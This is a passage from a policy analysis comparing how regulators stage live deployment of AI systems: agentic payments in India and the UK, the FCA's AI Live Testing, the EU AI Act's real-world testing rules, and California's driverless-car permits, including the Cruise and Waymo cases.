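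The press accounts differ on how much the user had to approve. Business Today wrote that the agent could pay only after explicit approval, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described users authorising purchases in advance up to a limit they had set. Users might review every purchase beforehand under the first arrangement but not the second, so a low error rate under the first would be weak evidence of a low rate under the second.

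The partners' stated aims were also vague. According to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* (2025), the pilot would examine how to expand the service and how UPI could let agents pay safely under the user's control. The first aim assumes that the service should expand. A regulator would learn more from the share of wrong purchases, the number of disputes and how often users withdrew permission.

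After the pilot, NPCI planned to launch a standard for agent payments across UPI at a Mumbai conference on September 10, 2026. Late on September 9, it told the industry that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the central bank still had to approve the standard. NPCI was working on user protection and on liability when an agent makes errors. The need for approval kept an unfinished system off a huge network, but it didn't stop agent payments in India. Pine Labs, a private company, had launched its own system for UPI in June, and Forkast described it as already in live use.

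### Banks draw a tighter line

In Europe, the bank Santander and the card network Mastercard completed a payment made by an AI agent through Santander's live payment systems. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Santander Complete EU's First Agentic Payment* reports that the payment took place in a "controlled environment". One successful payment shows that the systems can work together, but not how often they would fail.

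Large US banks have been more cautious about agents they don't run themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest now turn away agents that try to use a customer's login. The banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. This limits the agent more tightly than any spending cap, but it provides no evidence of how well the agent would handle payments.

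Other companies are testing whether they can identify an agent before trusting it with a payment. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit and the payment companies BILL and Billtrust. Identity checks could stop an impostor, but the agent in Luitel's example was the user's own. Many customers may also not be ready to delegate purchases. Mastercard found that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

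## Live tests supervised by regulators in the UK and the EU

Since October 2025 the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has run AI Live Testing, a scheme in which financial firms use AI systems on real customers with advice from the regulator and a technical consultancy. The European Union's AI Act instead sets conditions for live tests across many industries.

The FCA started its scheme partly because firms were cautious about using AI with customers. Its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) cites a survey of 118 firms in which 75% already used AI, but mostly for internal work. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) says the FCA wants to help firms past "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept (a working prototype) never becomes a product. The FCA also has a legal objective to support the UK's growth and competitiveness, so it has a stake in the success of the tests it will evaluate.

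### How a firm gets in

A firm applies online, and a panel from several FCA departments picks the participants. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which date from January 2026, an applicant needs:

- a mature prototype that it plans to launch within a few months
- a list of the risks that AI creates in this particular use
- a way to test the system in the live market against those risks
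- a use that matters to financial customers or markets, which may rule out tools for marketing or hiring
- any permission that the law already requires for the activity

The panel also looks for a mix of large and small firms and for uses that could help the UK economy. The FCA planned for about five to ten firms in each cohort.

The entry requirement seems to have become easier to meet. The April 2025 proposal would have required applicants to demonstrate "effective" testing before launch, while the later terms require "some" testing. That may help small firms with little money for testing, but customers could also encounter more faults.

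### Who does what during a test

The first phase, discovery, is a broad discussion of what the firm wants the AI system to achieve, who oversees it, how it works and whom it could harm. In the second phase, the FCA and its technical partner, the London company Advai, assess the firm's plans for testing and monitoring against the risks they have identified together. In the third, the firm runs the system with customers, monitors it and assesses the findings jointly with the FCA. Each cohort's tests last about six months.

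Advai's staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements and see everything a firm submits. They examine the whole system, including its input data, the controls on its output and the people who can intervene. Towers explains that the FCA can judge the risks only for a specific use. A model that explains pensions accurately in a laboratory could still mislead a customer if the firm gives it last year's account balance.

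The firm remains responsible for complying with the law, and the FCA does not audit or certify the system. The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, and a firm must discuss any material change in its use of AI with the regulator. These terms give some protection against scope creep, but expelling a firm would not in itself switch off its AI system. The FCA would have to use its ordinary powers over the firm to do that. The terms set no common cap, hard stop or pass mark. Each firm works out its own safeguards with the FCA.

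The FCA can relax its own rules for a participant by granting a waiver or modifying a requirement, and it can give individual guidance on how a rule applies. Its announcements of the two cohorts mention only advice and technical support, not waivers. Utah's prescribing pilots, by contrast, depend on the state's promise not to enforce certain rules.

The terms don't require firms to ask customers for consent to a test or even to tell them about it. Other duties may fill part of this gap, mainly the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid foreseeable harm and give customers the information they need.

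### Testing a lending model

The FCA's proposal illustrates the scheme with a lender that wants an AI model to help decide who gets credit. The lender could limit the volume of loans during the test, write a "stop button" procedure and have staff review the model's decisions. It would then track approval rates, interest rates and defaults, and compare how the model treats different groups and regions.

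If the lender limits the test to 500 loans of £4,000 each, it cannot lose more than the £2 million it has lent, plus interest and costs. But if 2,000 people apply and the model turns down 1,500, the cap does not protect those turned down by mistake. The lender would need a separate safeguard for them, such as a person who reviews every refusal.

Defaults are also slow to appear. After six months, someone with a three-year loan has made only about a sixth of the payments, and the economy may not have changed much. The FCA suggests that firms supplement the test with historical data. That would help with downturns, but a lender has repayment records only for people the old system accepted, so the data would reveal little about the applicants whom only the new model would accept, who are the main reason to adopt it.

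### The two cohorts

The FCA named seven firms in the first cohort and, in April 2026, eight in the second (FCA, 2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Scottish Widows, Palindrome, UBS |
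| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints, help with spending and saving | Payments by AI agents, investment support, credit score insights, checks on identity and money laundering |

The announcements don't match firms to uses or give the number of customers, the limits on the AI systems or the amount of money involved. Payments by agents are probably the most consequential item in the table, because an agent that pays the wrong person does harm immediately, whereas a customer has time to question a poor explanation of a credit score. As with India's ChatGPT pilot, it is unclear whether customers approved each payment or let the agent spend up to a limit.

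### What firms and critics asked for

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, 15 of them from firms it regulates. The other 52 came from consultancies, AI companies, trade associations, universities, civil society groups and others. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports strong support. Some supporters stood to gain, since consultancies and testing companies sell help that the scheme makes more valuable. The respondents included Advai, as well as NatWest and Palindrome, which both later took part in the scheme.

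Many requests were for clearer standards. Respondents wanted to know whether 90% accuracy is enough or a firm needs 95%, and whether an AI system has to match human staff or beat them. One firm said people tend to expect an AI system to be nearly perfect even when it already does better than a person could. Some asked the FCA to publish anonymous performance ranges for similar uses, so that a firm could see whether its results were normal.

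UK rules hold senior managers at financial firms personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent failings. A few other respondents said that managers hold back from AI because they don't know which steps would count. That uncertainty remains after the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned review of AI in retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the rules will stay as they are, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

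Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision, and a small number asked for a "safe harbour" (more lenient treatment for firms that share their findings, including failures). A firm that fears punishment has a reason to hide the failures other firms most need to know about. But a broad safe harbour would let a firm that harmed customers escape the consequences by reporting the harm. A narrower version could protect only firms that report quickly and compensate everyone affected.

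The January 2026 terms promise confidentiality but no safe harbour, and they say the FCA may use the findings in its other work. Firms may become more guarded if enforcement increases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned of a crackdown on failings the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms.

The most sceptical respondents doubted that anyone can adequately test the more capable models. They pointed out that a model may behave very differently in use than it did in validation, and that firms increasingly chain several models together after testing each one alone. A few raised rare events with severe consequences, which a six-month test will probably miss. Some suggested simulating a crisis, and others wanted firms to keep sending anonymous performance data to an incident database monitored by the FCA. The database would probably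 help more with rare failures than a longer test would, because it could combine data from many firms over several years.

### Guidance first, evaluation later

The FCA first proposed to publish its evaluation in spring 2026, then postponed it to late 2026 and again to the first quarter of 2027, partly because the tests can take months. The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026.

The proposed measures of success are the number of firms that applied and tested successfully, the types of model and their uses, any measurable effect on the market, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers and markets. Most of these track activity, and none explicitly covers harm. The FCA could fix this by including complaints, reversed decisions and abandoned tests in the final report. It has said that the scheme could become permanent, but not what results would lead it to end the scheme.

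The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a report on good and poor practice published on October 19, 2026, is the closest thing to interim findings. It draws its examples from ordinary supervision, talks with industry, AI Live Testing and a separate scheme that gives firms computing power and artificial data, so it is guidance rather than an evaluation of the live tests. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and resilience to breakdowns. A parliamentary committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of 2026, so the FCA had a reason not to wait for the evaluation.

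In November the FCA set out what it expects of companies that offer AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm stays responsible for an AI system even when another company supplies it, and must understand how autonomous the system is. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and who would be liable if they did. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance.

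More detailed rules may follow. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says the planned framework will cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has given it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable. The second cohort's payment tests could supply evidence on all of these if the FCA publishes enough detail. The most useful figures would be how often agents made payments that customers hadn't wanted and how many of those customers got their money back.

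### Two legal routes in the EU

The AI Act offers two ways to test a high-risk AI system on real people before it goes on the market. One is a regulatory sandbox, which Article 57 requires every EU member state to set up, alone or with other countries. A company in the sandbox receives guidance from the authority and, at the end, a report it can use to help show that its system complies with the Act. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the guidance in good faith, it is safe from administrative fines under the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes.

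Article 59 also lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects in the public interest. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) singles out as particularly challenging the condition that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. For example, a hospital could reuse old patient records to develop a diagnostic tool, but could not use that processing to choose those patients' treatment. To run a live pilot on them, it would need another legal basis.

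The other route, under Articles 60 and 61, is a test outside any sandbox. It was originally open to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and credit scoring. The Act attaches stricter conditions to this route because no sandbox authority is working alongside the company. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanation, says that the guarantees have to reflect what a test could do to individuals. The main conditions are:

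- The authority that supervises AI products in that country must approve the test and its plan.
- The company must register the test under an identification number that is unique across the EU.
- The test can last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. For a further six months, the company has to notify the authority and give its reasons.
- The people taking part must give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data.
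- Qualified overseers, both at the company that built the system and at any organisation using it, must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The company must report any serious incident. It then has to reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an explicit decision. This prevents a slow authority from blocking useful research, but an overworked one could approve a dangerous plan without reading it. The authority can, however, inspect a test unannounced once it is running.

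Registration helps regulators more than it helps the public. The company has to supply its contact details, a description of the system and a summary of its test plan, and keep the entry up to date. But under Article 71 only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. Researchers who want to know how many tests failed will therefore depend on companies to disclose the failures.

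The EU rules differ most from the UK scheme on consent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, a company must tell participants the nature, aims and length of the test, any inconvenience involved, that they can refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterward.

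Requiring consent can bias the results, because people who agree to let an AI system assess them may differ from those who refuse. They may be more comfortable with computers, for example, and make fewer mistakes when using the system. Consent may also be less free than it appears. A job applicant could reasonably fear that refusing would hurt their chances, even if the consent form says otherwise. An employer can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the hiring team collect the consents and by not telling recruiters who refused.

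### When a decision can be reversed

Decisions are easy to reverse in a well-designed hiring test. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and an AI system recommends 20 for interview. The recruiter reads all 200 applications before anyone is rejected, and can add people to the list or ignore it. Correcting a mistake at this stage takes only the recruiter's time.

The employer has to keep that option open, though. Once it sends the rejections, a good candidate may accept another job, and once it hires someone, it can't easily give the post to a person the system wrongly excluded. The test plan should therefore say when decisions become final and require the review to happen before then. Reading all 200 applications also uses up the time the system was supposed to save. The employer might accept this during a test, but it would not learn how well the system works when recruiters read only the shortlist.

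An AI system that ranks emergency calls, which the Act also treats as high-risk, might give a man with chest pain a low priority, leading the dispatcher to send the nearest ambulance to someone else. If the dispatcher notices the mistake 12 minutes later and moves him to the top of the list, that reverses the ranking but cannot undo the delay. This test meets the condition if the condition applies only to the system's output, but fails if it also applies to the consequences. The second reading protects people better and fits the word "effectively" in the Act, which would mean little if a correction could come too late to matter.

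The ambulance service could have the system rank calls silently while human dispatchers make every decision. The output would then automatically be disregarded, and the service could compare the two sets of rankings. But it wouldn't learn whether dispatchers follow bad advice under pressure, which is one of the main things a live test could reveal. Letting the system only raise a call's priority wouldn't solve the problem either, because when ambulances are scarce, moving one patient up the list makes another wait longer.

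Consent is just as difficult, because someone with chest pain can't read about a test's aims and duration before describing their symptoms. A sandbox may suit this case better, since the authority can negotiate safeguards for each test. For example, the test could begin with the silent comparison, and dispatchers could then see the system's advice only for calls that two people are already handling.

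### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the range of products that companies can test outside a sandbox. It extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include those on medical devices and toys.

The amendment also added Article 60a, which covers live tests for products in Section B of the same annex, such as cars, trains and aircraft. The tests are meant to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as accuracy and human oversight. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* shows that the tests are optional for governments. A member state that wants to allow them must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission. A carmaker may therefore be able to test in one country but not in its neighbour, unless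 the two adopt a joint framework.

This makes the conditions for consent and reversal more important. The pedestrians a test car passes cannot agree to take part as its driver can, and nobody can reverse a collision. A national framework for cars would have to rely more on limiting speed, routes and the number of vehicles.

### One lender under both systems

A lender with a new credit-scoring model would have a very different experience in the UK than in the EU. In the UK, it could choose to apply for the FCA's AI Live Testing. If the panel rejected its application, it could still launch the model under the ordinary rules, without the FCA's help. If the panel accepted it, specialists would question its risk assessment and its plan for monitoring customers, and the regulator would learn about the system while the lender was still adjusting it.

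In the EU, a test of the same model outside a sandbox would need an approved plan and the consent of every applicant. The lender would have to be able to reverse any refusal the model made. Any company that met the conditions could run such a test without competing for a few places. The authority would receive incident reports and the final outcome, but the law doesn't provide the lender with specialists like Advai's. A regulator could easily approve many tests this way and learn little from each.

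The UK scheme is easier to adapt. To include payments by AI agents, the FCA only had to select firms that wanted to test them, while the EU had to amend a law before medical devices could be tested under Article 60. But the FCA can also weaken its terms without a vote, as it appears to have done with testing before launch. It could keep most of this flexibility and still adopt two of the EU's conditions by requiring every participant to tell customers about the test and give them a way to have a person reverse the AI system's decision.

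## Driverless cars in California: permission in steps

California has issued permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. Over time it has let companies remove the driver, carry passengers and charge fares. Two companies have run large driverless taxi services there. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, part of Google's parent Alphabet, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers.

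### Two agencies and a ladder of permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it and charge them. The steps, as set out in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, are:

| Step | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
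| Testing with a safety driver | Testing | None |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing | None |
| Carrying passengers for free | Testing or driverless testing | Pilot |
| Charging fares | Deployment | Deployment |

A safety driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Under the 2018 rules, the driver had to have three years of driving experience and no drunk-driving offence in the previous ten years. The company also had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, according to the California Code of Regulations.

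To test without a driver, a company needed a communication link so that remote staff could monitor the car and talk to anyone inside. It also had to give the police a plan for dealing with its cars and tell local authorities where and when it would test.

To charge fares, a company must certify that its cars can obey all the rules of the road. The DMV must also be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The CPUC then asks for a passenger safety plan, described in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan has to explain, for example, what the company will do if someone threatens a passenger and how a blind passenger can find the right car.

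The main limit on each permit is the operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the company has designed the car to drive. The company proposes it, and the DMV must approve any larger area before the cars drive there. The first permits to charge fares, in 2022, did not allow driving in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC issues its first autonomous vehicle drivered deployment permits* (2022). By November 2025, Waymo had few limits left other than where its cars could drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog, and excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can tighten these limits itself from day to day. The statement sets no maximum number of cars.

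Until 2026 California's permit system had two serious gaps. Companies didn't have to drive a minimum distance at one step before applying for the next. The state also required less safety data as more people were exposed to the cars. Companies that were testing had to report crashes and "disengagements", the occasions when the car or its driver switched off the self-driving system. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out that companies with a deployment permit had to report neither to the DMV. In practice the DMV still received crash reports, and federal rules required companies to file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

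The CPUC collected its own data every quarter. A 2020 CPUC proposal listed pick-up and drop-off locations, miles driven, fuel type, rides for disabled people and service to disadvantaged communities. This data is much more useful for judging who benefits from robotaxis than for judging whether the cars are safe.

### Cruise, from the August vote to the end of the service

Cruise received the first permit for free driverless rides in June 2021 and the first for paid ones in June 2022, according to the CPUC.

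San Francisco officials were already worried in January 2023, when the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. The authority described emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes and some for hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

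On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the permit. It didn't want to go that far, so it persuaded Cruise to cut its fleet by half.

On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here it made her injuries worse because the car didn't register that she was underneath. The fleet cut had halved the number of cars that might encounter such a situation, but the undiscovered fault remained in the rest.

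Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it to several groups of officials, but that internet problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Even by this more favorable account, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, but its staff didn't mention it because they had decided to rely on the video to show it.

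The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay:

- $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case over the information it had withheld
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
- a $500,000 criminal fine, after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation

These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person at the wheel. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, and by February 2025 it was clear that the service would not return. The company kept some of the technology for its driver-assistance system, Super Cruise. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists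 all three of Cruise's passenger permits as suspended.

A staged permit system depends on the quality of the reports regulators receive. The DMV did take Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the collision, but it acted on information it got through another agency. A company that had given every agency the same incomplete information might have kept its permits for much longer. Regulators could avoid this by having a car's recordings sent to them automatically after any injury, before the company's staff decide how to present the crash.

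By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only one other company, and that case went better. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after its self-driving system shut down. Tiny rounding errors had made the software wrongly conclude that it had lost track of its location. The DMV withdrew the permit and later let the company return with a safety driver, one permission level lower. NHTSA accepted the company's fix for the three affected cars.

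### Waymo's expansion and its crash record

Waymo expanded by adding territory, and each time it needed both agencies:

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| San José and nearby areas | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
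| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

The second check was less strict than the table suggests. After the first approval, CPUC staff decided only whether Waymo's revised passenger safety plan was complete and met the existing requirements. They left driving safety to the DMV.

Between 2023 and September 2025, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claimed in November 2026 to have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

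In its research papers, Waymo has calculated these reductions by comparing its cars' crashes per million miles driven with nobody at the wheel to the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate comes mainly from police records, which omit many minor crashes because people don't report them. Waymo has to report even small crashes, so its researchers raise the human figures to compensate. They also adjust for where in each city the cars drive, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

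Each adjustment rests on estimates, and Waymo chose them. But a gap this large can survive a big mistake. If the researchers had made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are, the true reduction in injury crashes would be 64% instead of 82%. The figure for serious crashes would still be 90%, although it relies on far fewer events and is therefore more sensitive to chance. (For deaths, 61.5 million miles is too few to say much, since American drivers cause or suffer only a little over one death per 100 million miles.)

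A better objection is that "human drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. The right comparison depends on whose driving the robotaxi replaces. The headline figure overstates the safety gain for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi, and probably understates it for one who would have driven home from a bar.

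The federal crash totals can't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers without the distance driven. In the 12 months before the committee's June 2026 hearing, self-driving car companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These numbers cover all companies and include crashes that other drivers caused.

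### Faults that a small fleet would not have revealed

On December 20, 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that they can go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at around the same time that staff fell behind, leaving cars waiting in traffic for an answer.

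Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request. If ten cars send requests at once, they all get an answer within 30 seconds. If 800 do, the last one waits 20 minutes. In a trial with ten cars, the confirmation check would have looked like a good safeguard. Human override depends on how many people are available, and a fault that affects the whole fleet occupies them all at once.

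Waymo has since updated its software to help its cars interpret traffic lights that have lost power. In May 2026, before approving the latest expansion, CPUC staff asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders, and the staff accepted the answer.

Illegally passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but it doesn't affect a robotaxi company's crash rate unless the car hits someone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymos had illegally passed its stopped buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, including several times after a software update that Waymo had expected to help. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. Waymo issued a recall that December, which for a robotaxi usually means changing the software.

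A flooded road led to another recall. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed, but kept going. NHTSA found that the cars might not stop fully for standing water on faster roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

Freeways have been the longest-running problem. Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused those rides after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. Its recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on July 29 and planned to extend them to its California markets soon.

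On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

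Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That label is hard to accept after more than a dozen earlier cases and a recall meant to fix the problem. The DMV's finding is still consistent with Waymo's crash figures. Construction zones account for a small share of miles driven, so a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to road workers.

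The ban is also much better targeted than anything the DMV could have imposed on Cruise in August 2023. Waymo can still run its service on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the ban lifted, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV hasn't given a timetable, and in the published accounts it hasn't said how many trouble-free miles would count as proof.

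### The new rules of April 2026

The DMV could impose this ban because it had just rewritten its rules. It published a first draft in August 2024, made a formal proposal in April 2025, revised the text twice after public comments and adopted it on April 28, 2026. The legislature had already passed a law in 2024, AB 1777, in response to complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. The committee's briefing connects many of the changes to earlier experience on the roads:

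| What happened | What the rules now do |
|---|---|
| Cruise halved its fleet only because it agreed to | The DMV can limit a company's fleet, area, hours, road types, speed or weather, or require a person in the car |
| Driverless cars got in the way of firefighters and police | Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes |
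| The DMV learned of stalled cars from social media and the news | Companies must report each case in which a person has to retrieve or drive a stalled car |
| Rear-end collisions made up 58% of reported crashes from 2018 to 2022 | Companies must report hard braking during testing |
| Deployment permits required no crash reports to the DMV | Companies must report crashes under every type of permit |

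The reports on stalled cars should be especially useful. They must record how long the car blocked the lane, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, whether it stopped on rail tracks, and whether several cars from the same company stalled at the same time. The last item would directly reveal another power-cut failure.

Companies no longer have to report disengagements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports gave little meaningful information about safety, because they included routine and precautionary interventions. A cautious company whose test drivers took over early could look worse than a reckless one. Companies must now report when a test driver took over because the system had failed. These cases are closer to what the public cares about, but companies have more room to decide what counts as a failure.

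Police can also now write a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. Since the DMV again gets the evidence from the company, it would be better if the police also sent the DMV a copy themselves.

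The rules now require a set amount of testing between steps. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for deployment. For trucks and other heavy vehicles, which are allowed on California's roads without a driver for the first time, each requirement is 500,000 miles. The committee adds that only 100,000 of each 500,000 miles have to be driven in California.

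The 50,000 miles required for cars is a short distance. Waymo's California fleet averaged about 61,000 miles a day between 2023 and September 2025, so it would have met the requirement in less than a day. The requirement will keep out companies with barely tested prototypes, but it probably wouldn't reveal faults as rare as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes.

Much therefore depends on the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car, its software and the company's operations are safe. After companies commented on the draft, the DMV decided to ask for a comprehensive description of how the evidence supports the argument instead of all the evidence, because the full material can be highly technical and very long. An agency without enough specialists might indeed learn little from it. But after Cruise, it seems unwise to rely on a company's summary without checking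 parts of it. The DMV could ask for the full evidence on a few points that the company wouldn't know in advance.

### The cities that want a say

The new rules let local emergency officials temporarily order driverless cars out of an area, but cities still can't decide whether a robotaxi service can operate on their streets. The DMV's rewrite did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

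In early 2026 San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System protested to the CPUC against Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block buses and trolley tracks, as stalled cars had blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. It also said that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, which the agency regulates, and that cities and counties should have a say in the decision. Its taxi committee added that cab companies face local rules that don't apply to robotaxis.

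Waymo answered that neither protest had identified anything missing from its passenger safety plan. It argued that the CPUC had already refused to give cities a veto because that would create a patchwork of local rules. This argument has some merit, since taxi rides often cross city boundaries and a company can't sensibly change how its cars operate every few miles. The CPUC also received 29 favourable responses to the original request, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and organisations for blind people, who gain a great deal from driverless cars.

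CPUC staff rejected the protests without deciding whether San Diego's fears were justified. Under the commission's rules, a protest in this kind of review cannot challenge a policy the commission has already settled. Staff referred road safety questions to the DMV and local control questions to a separate rulemaking. This was legally reasonable, but it left San Diego with nowhere to get a ruling on the trolley tracks before the service was approved.

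The rulemaking is still open. On October 29, 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside a CPUC meeting to demand more local power (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). Some of the drivers were also defending their jobs, but that doesn't make the safety complaint wrong. Local transport officials repeated their call in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

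The CPUC could give cities a say in its decisions without giving them a veto. It could require companies to share their reports of stalled cars with the cities where the cars stopped. It could also answer any city's safety objection in writing before approving an expansion. San Diego could then check how often Waymos block its trolleys, and Waymo would still have one set of rules for the whole state.

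## What the cases share and where they differ

Every operator in these cases limits what the AI system may do and gives someone the power to step in. The cases differ more in what allows the system to advance and who supplies the evidence.

| Case | What is capped | Who can intervene, and when | What opens the next stage | Who measures | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
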